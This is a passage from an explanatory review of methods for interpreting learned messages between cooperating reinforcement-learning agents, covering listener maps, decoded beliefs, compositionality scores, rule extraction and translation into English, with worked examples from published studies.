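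This is a speaker map in the navigator's frame of reference. It needs no list of places, because it pools samples from 1,000 episodes in many different buildings. However, a program, not the agents, set that frame by cropping and rotating the oracle's map so that the navigator was always at the centre and facing the same way. An oracle given a fixed map might have developed words for rooms or compass directions instead.

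The free vectors also show that interpreting one message in isolation can be misleading. The plot of the reply was nearly symmetrical between left and right, so the researchers ignored the side when they tested whether a classifier could recover the goal's direction. It chose the right one of four ranges of angle 58% of the time, against 25% by chance. In single-goal episodes, the oracle's opening message had already given the side, with one number indicating a goal on the left and the other a goal on the right. Someone who saw only the plot of the reply would miss this and might conclude that the oracle couldn't tell the navigator which way to turn.

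### Did the navigator listen?

The colour plots, position plots and classifiers relate messages to what the sender observed, so they are evidence of positive signalling. Patel and colleagues' evidence of positive listening is the pooled table of actions described earlier. For example, the navigator never declared a goal found after the symbol for "further in front", but it had no reason to do so that far from its goal.

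The results with random messages are better evidence. The random vectors had the same mean and variance as real ones, so unfamiliar values probably don't explain why agents found only 28% of goals instead of 63%. However, the researchers randomised messages in both directions, so the replies may have misled the navigator, or the oracle may have lacked the information it needed to describe the right goal.

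In another test, they added an incorrect goal to the building but not to the oracle's map. The share of goals found dropped to 29%, or to 7% after adjusting for path length. Random messages had not hurt performance when the goal was in view, so the navigator seems to have relied on its camera more than the oracle at close range. It is therefore surprising that the oracle used most of its symbols for goals within the navigator's field of view. This may be because a goal can be straight ahead but hidden behind a wall, in which case a precise message would help the navigator.

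These tests don't show what a particular message makes the navigator do. A listener map could, if it plotted messages instead of places. A researcher would save the navigator's image and memory at one moment in normal play, vary the oracle's reply and record the preferred action each time. The plot for two weighted words would be a line from 0 to 1 divided into sections by action, and the plot for free vectors would be a square with one number on each axis and an arrow at each point for the preferred action. The boundaries would show which differences between messages change the navigator's preferred action, without anyone having to choose cut-offs such as 0.2 and 0.8. Those cut-offs are questionable for the oracle's replies, which were spread fairly evenly across the range. The researcher would need to repeat the plot for many saved moments, including some with the goal hidden, and avoid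 vectors unlike any that the oracle sends.

Jain and colleagues plotted messages against the partner's actions instead of the sender's observations. When one agent put a large weight on the first word of its reply, its partner consistently stayed still. A small weight was associated with the partner moving the television. Both agents entered both replies into the same function to choose a joint strategy, so each reply affected its sender's action as well as its partner's. The word may therefore be better understood as a vote on what the pair should do than as an instruction to the partner.

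### Drawing what the listener expects to see

All of these methods interpret a message through the sender's situation or the listener's actions. In *Emergent Communication with World Models*, Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020) instead decoded what the listener expected to find. Their task was a small 2D maze with a flag in one of two corridors. The speaker saw the whole maze, while the listener saw only one square in each direction and had time to explore one corridor.

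The listener works in four steps:

1. A network compresses the listener's current view into a short code.
2. A second network combines this code with the message to predict the codes of views later in the episode, and stores the result as a belief.
3. The policy chooses an action from the belief and the current view.
4. For the researcher's benefit, a decoder turns the belief into a picture.

The network learns to make these predictions from what the listener later sees, so it never needs the speaker's view. The researchers followed one message through training. Early pictures showed only the general appearance of the maze, and later ones showed a flag in the right-hand corridor.

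Such a picture can show an effect of the message before the listener acts on it. Suppose the listener is several steps from the fork and has to walk straight ahead whatever the message. A listener map would have the same arrow for every message, and the causal influence on the next move would be zero, but the pictures could already differ between messages. The method also doesn't need a list of places, so in principle it could work in a 3D building.

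It relies on several assumptions about the task. The speaker must be trustworthy, so that what it describes tends to appear on routes that earn a high reward. Across many episodes, the listener must see the thing described more often than irrelevant things. Objects must also stay in place, or a later view wouldn't show what the speaker saw when it sent the message.

The pictures were coarse because only the flag's position varied between episodes, so the flag always appeared together with its stretch of corridor and the two couldn't be separated. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky accept that the difference between "go left" and "the flag is down the left corridor" didn't matter in their task. They expect more varied mazes to produce sharper pictures. Success also dropped sharply when the flag was further away, so it is uncertain how well the method would work in larger scenes.

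A clear picture wouldn't prove that the policy uses the belief the way the picture suggests. To check, a researcher could keep the listener's view the same, replace its belief with one formed from another message, and see whether the listener takes the other corridor.

### Clusters of messages and sudden certainty

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) trained each agent to compress its own view into a message from which it could reconstruct that view. In one task, two agents on a 10×10 grid had to open a red door and then a blue one on the opposite side. Each agent saw only a 3×3 area. Each message was a string of ten binary symbols, so there were 1,024 possible messages.

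The researchers plotted about 4,096 messages from ten episodes with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. They used an algorithm to find dense groups of points and looked at what the agents saw when they sent the messages in each group. One group came from moments when neither agent could see a door, and another from moments when the red door was open.

Clustering is quick and works for long vectors, but the distances between clusters on a t-SNE plot are unreliable, and t-SNE can split a continuous range of messages into separate groups. Each of the ten episodes supplied about 400 messages, so a cluster may partly reflect one long stretch of a single episode. The clusters are also evidence only of signalling, and the agents were almost certain to signal because their training rewarded messages that described their views.

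For evidence of listening, Lin and colleagues measured the entropy of the listener's policy:

H(x,m) = −Σ π(a|x,m) · ln π(a|x,m)

The sum is over actions. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action, and at most 1.79 nats for the six actions in the door task. Over 256 episodes, the entropy of the agent that opened the blue door fell sharply once the red door was open. In a second task, where three agents had to reach a goal, the last agent's entropy also fell sharply when the first agent arrived.

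The researchers lined up the episodes by these events, not by a change of message, so something other than the message could have caused the drop. In the door task, the agent near the blue door probably couldn't see the red one, which makes the message a plausible cause. In the goal task, the last agent may have become more certain because it could see the goal.

Entropy can also miss a strong effect. In the earlier example with words A and B, the listener prefers to go up after A and right after B, but the entropy is 0.94 nats after either word. A useful message can even raise entropy, for instance when an agent learns that the corridor it was about to enter is empty. Swapping "red door open" for "no doors visible", with everything else the same, would test a message's effect more directly.

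The agents' rewards are stronger evidence that they used the messages. In the door task, they averaged 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for agents trained without a channel. In the goal task, they finished in 104 steps instead of 169.

### Newer studies of learned messages

Plots of this kind are still common. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar method, UMAP, and treats compact clusters as a sign of a shared communication pattern that improves coordination. But messages containing little information would also form compact clusters. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) plots the messages from six steps of one successful episode, which is too little data to establish what any message usually means.

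Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*, used a method that needs no clusters. Two agents jointly moved a point to trace a star. Each saw one of the point's coordinates clearly and the other only roughly or not at all, and they exchanged two-number messages. The researchers checked whether the point was in similar positions at moments when the messages were similar. Bouchacourt and Baroni compared agents' representations of photographs in much the same way. Ochiai and colleagues used the same technique, representational similarity analysis, to compare symbol sequences with what each agent saw.

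The score is high if the messages preserve the layout of the space, even if they rotate or flip it, so a researcher doesn't have to translate individual messages. Nomura and colleagues describe it as a measure of positive signalling. It can't replace a test of listening. In their results, messages from separate agents reflected the point's position better than messages computed from both agents' internal states, yet the agents with connected states coordinated better. The researchers suggest that the separate agents used their messages poorly. When these agents had to act without their partner's messages, they performed consistently worse only if each agent couldn't see one coordinate at all.

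Another approach is to restore a finite vocabulary. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), agents replace each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. With 16 entries, a message takes four bits. The paper labels entries 1–4 "target discovery", 5–8 "obstacle avoidance", 9–12 "coordination requests" and 13–16 "status updates". Codebook entries have no natural order, so these consecutive, equal blocks suggest that someone renumbered the entries or simplified the groups. The labels come from a clustering analysis, but with only 16 messages, it would be easy to check them by testing each message on a listener.

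A small vocabulary helps only if it can express what the task requires. In *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025), an observer used 27 possible messages to guide a rescuer to a survivor on one of 27 squares, and the agents learned a spatial code. When the observer also had to describe an obstacle, the agents never settled on a stable code. If the obstacle could be on any of the other 26 squares, there would be 702 arrangements to describe. The study also attributes the failure to chance, since a few unlucky collisions can undo a link the rescuer has begun to learn between a message and a place.

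### Robots that exchange maps and sentences

Many recent robot teams avoid invented codes. In *DeCoNav* (2026), robots send readable packets listing the current room, the main objects in view and the state of the task. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), agents broadcast their position and a map of their surroundings, and the recipient merges the maps according to how recent and reliable each part is. The drone and ground robot in *Air-Ground Collaborative Vision-and-Language Navigation via Shared Bird's-Eye Maps* (2026) share an overhead map, so a spatial relation means the same to both regardless of which way each is facing. Patel and colleagues' oracle, by contrast, had to express everything relative to the navigator.

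A recipient may understand every word of a message and still misidentify the object it refers to. *SpatialToM* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, includes a case where two agents explore the same rooms in turn and see several objects of the same kind. One agent then reports what it saw and where the objects were relative to each other. The model has to work out which reports are about objects the other agent had already seen.

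*Where Do You Mean?* (Jian, 2026) proposes testing this kind of understanding through interventions. A robot with a view from above describes a target's location to robots on the ground in ordinary sentences, without coordinates or a shared map. Each recipient interprets the sentence from its own view and updates a private belief. One planned experiment replays twice the moment after a robot drops an object it was loading onto a carrier. The carrier's view, the teammate's report and the available actions are the same in both replays, but the report can change the carrier's belief in only one. Any difference in what the carrier does next would show the report's effect. Another planned experiment swaps or erases beliefs while keeping the images and dialogue the same, much like the check on decoded pictures.

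These experiments would work like a listener map, but at a single well-chosen moment instead of at every square. Jian hasn't run them yet. By November 2026, the simulated robots had completed two full deliveries by following a script, and the belief and dialogue systems were still to come.

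## Rules, translation and human language as routes to interpretation

Drawing a listener map requires access to the listener's network. Many researchers instead start from a record of what the speaker saw and sent. They use it to score how closely words match concepts, extract rules, or translate the code into English. Others avoid having to interpret an invented code by teaching agents English words from the start.

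### Scoring the match between words and concepts

Suppose a speaker sends two symbols to tell a listener which quarter of a room contains the goal. It could use either of these codes:

| Quarter | Plain code | Diagonal code |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | AC | AC |
| Top right | AD | BD |
| Bottom left | BC | BC |
| Bottom right | BD | AD |

Both codes identify the quarter perfectly. In the plain code, A means top, B bottom, C left and D right. In the diagonal code, C and D still mean left and right, but A means either of two diagonally opposite quarters, and B means either of the other two.

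Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, introduced a score for this difference. Context independence measures whether a symbol keeps its meaning whatever other symbols come with it:

CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(m_c|c) · p(c|m_c)

The sum runs over a list C of concepts, and m_c is the symbol that best predicts concept c. The formula multiplies the probability of the symbol given the concept by the probability of the concept given the symbol. For the plain code, with top, bottom, left and right as the concepts, every product is 1, so the score is 1. In the diagonal code, each symbol appears for one top quarter and one bottom quarter, so for "top" and "bottom" both probabilities are a half and their product is a quarter. The overall score is 0.63.

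Bogin and colleagues applied the measure to agents on a 5×5 grid, where the speaker told the listener the colour and number of blocks to collect. They estimated the probabilities with an early machine-translation method that aligns symbols with concepts. In one code, which scored 0.74, symbol 7 always meant yellow and another symbol usually gave the number, but the message for "three blue" was the single symbol 9.

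A code can work well and still score low. When the researchers gave every task its own fixed, random string of symbols, the listener solved almost every task with eight colours and three numbers, yet such codes scored only 0.09 to 0.17. The score also penalises synonyms. If a speaker alternates evenly between two words for red, red can't score more than a half.

Topographic similarity measures whether similar inputs get similar messages, and Peters and colleagues describe it as widely used. For every pair of inputs, a researcher measures the distance between the inputs and the distance between their messages, then calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. In the plain code, neighbouring quarters differ in one feature and their messages in one symbol, while opposite quarters differ in two features and their messages in two symbols, so the correlation is 1. In the diagonal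 code, the messages for the two top quarters have no symbols in common, but those for opposite quarters share one, and the correlation is −0.5.

*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) reports positive topographic similarity in all its experiments with neural agents. But a listener could do equally well with either the plain or the diagonal code, and *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) notes that recent studies found little correlation between topographic similarity and task success.

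The result also depends on how the researcher defines distance. *From Grunts to Lexicons* measured it using the positions and values of the items its agents foraged for. In a building, two squares on either side of a wall are close in a straight line but may be a long walk apart. A code organised around routes could then score badly if distance is measured in a straight line and well if it is measured by walking distance.

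Context independence is still used, for example as one of five measures in *CtD* (2026), a study of how agents learn to combine symbols. Both scores depend only on the speaker's messages, and Lowe and colleagues class context independence as a measure of signalling. If a listener ignored A and B and searched the whole left side after C, neither score would change. The problem would be visible in the listener maps, which would be identical for AC and BC.

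### Finding messages about relative position

These measures need a list of concepts, and a researcher may not know in advance which spatial relations the agents talk about. In *Speaking Your Language*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) designed a game in which the speaker had to describe a number's position relative to other numbers. The listener saw a long list of numbers, while the speaker saw only five neighbouring entries with the target missing, such as 12, 10, ?, 3, 15. The speaker didn't know where in the list these entries came from, so it had to convey something like "the one after 10". Messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of 26, and the listener chose the target from several candidates. In all 16 pairs of agents, the listener chose correctly more than 98% of the time.

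To interpret the messages, the researchers used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which linguists use to find words that tend to occur together:

NPMI(g,c) = ln [ P(g,c) / ( P(g) · P(c) ) ] / ( −ln P(g,c) )

Here g is a message or part of one, and c is something the speaker saw. The score is 1 if they always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together. Suppose a pair of symbols appears in 10% of messages, the number 18 appears in 10% of the speaker's views, and they occur together 8% of the time. If they were unrelated, they would occur together 1% of the time, so the score is 0.82.

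The matching works in four steps:

1. Score whole messages against places such as "first in the list", and against particular numbers in particular positions.
2. Score single symbols and pairs of symbols against each number, wherever it appears in the speaker's view.
3. When part of a message matches a number, score the rest of the message against that number's position relative to the target.
4. Enter the matches that score above a threshold in a dictionary.

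In one pair's dictionary, the symbols 0-2 stood for the number 18, and a 7 in front meant the target was two places to the right, so 7-0-2 meant "two to the right of 18". Only a quarter of the pairs developed messages with a separate part for position.

Lipinski and colleagues then tested the dictionaries on the listeners. They created new lists, composed messages from the dictionary entries and checked whether the listener chose the right number. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. These are the results in *Speaking Your Language*:

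| Entries used | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole messages for places at the ends of the list | 90% | 94% |
| Whole messages for a number and its position | 36% | 37% |
| Parts for the number only | 22% | 28% |
| Parts for the number and its position | 30% | 78% |

The 78% in the paper's abstract was the best result, and the average was only 10 points above guessing. The entries that worked well covered about 1% of messages. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, which inflates the results a little. The listeners were almost always right with the speaker's own messages, so the dictionaries evidently missed most of what those messages conveyed.

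Lipinski and colleagues suspect that the meaning of some parts depends on context. A researcher could check this with the equivalent of a listener map, by repeatedly sending 7-0-2 while moving 18 to each place in the list and recording which number the listener chose. This map could distinguish an entry that is wrong everywhere from one that is right in some contexts, which an average of 30% can't do.

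### Extracting rules from messages

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, from January 2026, presents an algorithm that looks for rules without exceptions. Suppose a speaker uses these messages for the four quarters of the room:

| Quarter | Message |
|---|---|
| Top left | 5-1-7-3 |
| Bottom left | 5-1-7-4 |
| Top right | 5-2-8-3 |
| Bottom right | 5-2-8-4 |

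ASRD would find the rule for left and right like this:

1. Group the messages by the attribute of interest, here the side of the room.
2. Find the positions that stay constant within each group. The left-hand messages all start with 5-1-7 and the right-hand ones with 5-2-8.
3. Combine positions that change together. The middle two numbers change from 1-7 to 2-8, so they form a single pattern.
4. Drop any position that is constant in every group. The 5 is always there, so it doesn't distinguish left from right.

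The rule is that 1-7 means left and 2-8 means right. Grouping by row instead would show that a final 3 means top and a final 4 means bottom.

The study applied ASRD to ten speakers and ten listeners that played a picture-guessing game with two sets of images. One set contained simple drawings of two shapes in 100 combinations of shape and relative position. The other contained photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas. The agents' networks processed the image features in three ways, and topographic similarity is out of 100:

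| Images and processing | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | Rules per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings, features averaged over the image | 23.5% | 12.6 | 6 |
| Drawings, features kept separate | 36.0% | 21.9 | 8 |
| Drawings, separate with preset connections | 27.4% | 24.4 | 10 |
| Photographs, features averaged over the image | 95.4% | 0.1 | 19–24 |
| Photographs, features kept separate | 95.0% | 0.2 | 17–25 |
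| Photographs, separate with preset connections | 94.1% | 0.0 | 12–17 |

The agents communicated far better about the photographs, where their codes had almost no structure. For one speaker, each rule linked an entire message to a single value of one attribute, such as "skateboarding". A large number of rules therefore does not show that a code is orderly.

For drawings with averaged features, seven of the ten positions in each message never changed. The other three conveyed things like whether both shapes were filled in. ASRD found no rule for where the shapes were relative to each other, and the researchers concluded that the messages contained no information about this. This conclusion is too strong, because ASRD requires a pattern to hold in every message it keeps. If a symbol accompanied "above" 90% of the time, it would be informative but produce no rule. The researchers discarded rare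 variants of messages before the analysis, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

ASRD uses only the speaker's messages, so its rules may not match what the listener uses. In the example with four quarters, the speaker always sends 1 and 7 together, so its messages can't show whether the listener relies on the 1, the 7 or both. To test this, a researcher could draw a listener map for 5-1-8-3, a mixture the speaker never sends. Arrows to the left would suggest that the listener relies on the 1, and arrows to the right that it relies on the 8. Because the mixture is unfamiliar, it would be sensible to check first that the listener responds to the normal messages as the rule predicts.

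### Translation by matching beliefs

Translating an invented code is difficult because nobody speaks both it and English. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) used records of agents playing a game with each other and of people playing the same game with each other. They treated a message and an English phrase as equivalent if a listener should draw the same conclusion about what the speaker sees from either one.

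Write x_a for what the speaker observes, x_b for what the listener observes and z for the message. The belief that a message should produce follows from Bayes' rule:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) ∝ p(z | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b)

The mismatch between a message z and a phrase z′ is the average divergence between their beliefs:

q(z, z′) = E [ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

The average covers situations in which players would be likely to use z and z′. The translation is the phrase with the smallest mismatch.

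Suppose agents send a certain word whenever the goal is in either of the two top quarters. In the same game, people say "okay" in 60% of rounds, wherever the goal is. They say "top" in 30% of rounds with a goal at the top and never otherwise. A translator that picks the phrase people use most often in the same situations would choose "okay", which conveys nothing about the goal and has a mismatch of 0.69 nats. "Top" has a mismatch of zero because it leads to exactly the same belief as the agents' word.

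Matching beliefs can give a different translation from matching actions. Andreas and colleagues describe a game with three shapes in which the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", depending on the size of the target. One language has a name for every shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. "Many" is closest in meaning to "hexagon". But in this game only "few" makes the listener pull the right lever, so a translator that matched only actions would have to choose "few", which is false of a hexagon.

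Andreas and colleagues call the belief-based meaning semantic and the action-based meaning pragmatic. They chose the semantic meaning because they wanted people to form true beliefs about how a system works. A listener map shows the pragmatic meaning.

They also proved that this choice limits the loss of reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average mismatch is at most D, and listeners choose the best action given their beliefs, translation reduces the expected reward by at most √(2D). A mismatch of 0.02 nats could reduce it by up to 0.2. At 0.5 nats or more, the bound is at least 1, the full range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing.

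The most demanding test was a driving game in which two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross paths without colliding. The researchers collected nearly 400 games between people. To evaluate the translations, they had a listener guess which of two situations a message came from:

| Translation method | Agent's message, simulated person guesses | Person's message, agent guesses |
|---|---|---|
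| Random phrase | 50% | 50% |
| Most frequent phrase | 45% | 45% |
| Matching beliefs | 57% | 61% |

Without translation, agents guessed correctly from other agents' messages 85% of the time, and the simulated person guessed correctly from people's messages 77% of the time. Translating by matching beliefs worked best but still lost most of the information. It had little effect on driving, where agents playing alongside recorded human drivers completed 67% of games with belief-based translations and 64% with random ones.

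This method calculates what a perfectly rational listener should believe, using only the speaker's policy and the probabilities of different situations. The translation would stay the same even if the real listener ignored the message. A listener map could show whether a car slows down when it receives a message that the method translates as a warning.

### Translation with language models

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained a translation system on separate collections of agents' messages from a picture-guessing game and ordinary English captions, without any paired examples. The system learned to translate in both directions by converting text into the other language and back.

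BLEU, one measure of quality, scores a translation's overlap with a reference text out of 100. The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 against human captions, compared with 0.07 for messages from untrained agents. The same system scored 5.7 when it translated Chinese captions. On a measure of how well a text fits its picture, the best translations scored 0.19, real captions 0.29 and translations of untrained agents' messages 0.15. The best translations thus covered less than a third of the distance from meaningless messages to real captions.

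Some translations contained things that weren't in the picture. One ended with "and a mouse", which Levy and colleagues attribute to the system's tendency to produce captions of a typical length. Such translations are harder to judge than a dictionary, because a fluent sentence can look convincing even when part of it has no basis in the message. For future work, Levy and colleagues suggest translating a message into English and back, then testing how well the listener understands the result.

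General-purpose language models may make translation easier. Wu and Xiao propose showing a model examples of agents' behaviour and the state of the environment, then asking it to describe the code. For more complex codes, they suggest training a model on both the agents' messages and human text.

### Teaching agents to use human words

Researchers can also train agents to use words with established meanings. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) describes an early attempt, in which the speaker alternated between playing a picture-guessing game and learning the conventional names of objects. Many of the speaker's symbols then matched the names people would use, and the researchers tested the symbols by having people play the listener's role.

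Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that move around to describe what they see in words. In the main task, four agents on an 18×18 grid had to catch two moving prey, and each agent could see only a 5×5 area. A hand-written program described what an agent saw in phrases such as "Prey North". The agents simultaneously learned to produce these descriptions, match them with observations, and earn reward.

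In five tasks, the researchers compared agents that used words with three types of agents that invented their own continuous messages. Two of these three types were also trained to make their messages reflect what they saw, one by reconstructing observations and the other by imitating a numerical representation of the English descriptions. The agents that used words performed best in all five tasks by the end of training and learned faster in three.

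The advantage over invented codes probably comes partly from learning to describe what the agents see, apart from any improvement in communication. Agents that learned to describe what they saw but never exchanged messages did better than ordinary agents without communication. The descriptions mentioned only things that mattered for the task, so they taught the agents what to pay attention to.

The researchers also mixed agents from different training runs. Agents with invented codes did clearly worse as the teams became more mixed, as expected when each team has its own arbitrary code. Agents that used words did best in every combination and declined only moderately. Since these agents all learned the same phrases, their decline may reflect different habits of movement or different responses to the same words.

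Working with people is another reason to use readable messages, but people don't keep to a fixed list of phrases. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agents trained on messages written by a language model coped well with new messages. Designers can also keep an invented code but make it easier to learn. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, found that people learned agents' symbols faster and better when the symbols came from a set of learned prototypes rather than unrelated labels.

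### Does "north" mean north to the listener?

Even when agents communicate in readable words, the listener may not act on their ordinary meaning. Training on descriptions ties a word to what the speaker sees, but the listener learns from reward how to respond to it. The listener could ignore "Prey North" or treat it as an order to go up.

Toquebiau and colleagues carried out a small test of this. They put agents in an empty grid, sent them messages about prey that wasn't there, and measured the change in each action's probability:

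c(a) = p(a | message) / p(a | no message) − 1

The agents generally became more likely to move in the direction named. The effect was less clear for "Prey West", because these agents already tended to go left without a message. The formula contributes to this because it measures relative change. If an agent already goes left 60% of the time, the score for going left can't exceed 0.67, whereas an action that rises from 10% to 30% scores 2. Subtracting the probabilities instead would make the directions easier to compare.

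Unlike a listener map, this shows one set of changes for each message rather than one for each square. The listener's location matters here because it can help show what the words mean. The vocabulary includes "Center", so the words probably refer to parts of the grid rather than directions from the listener. After "Prey North", an agent in the southern half should go up on either reading, but an agent in the top row would keep pushing against the wall only if it had learned "go up".

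A researcher could place the agent on each of the 324 squares, send it each phrase, and plot how its behaviour differs from when it receives no message. This works best if the agents were often silent during training. The agent should start with the same saved memory for every map.

Even an arrow pointing away from the prey wouldn't prove that the listener had misunderstood. With two prey to catch, the listener might leave the northern one to its teammates and look for the other. To test this explanation, the researcher could add a message that the second prey is in the south, then change the message to east. If the arrows pointed south and then east, the listener would be using "Prey North" in its ordinary sense while going after the other prey.
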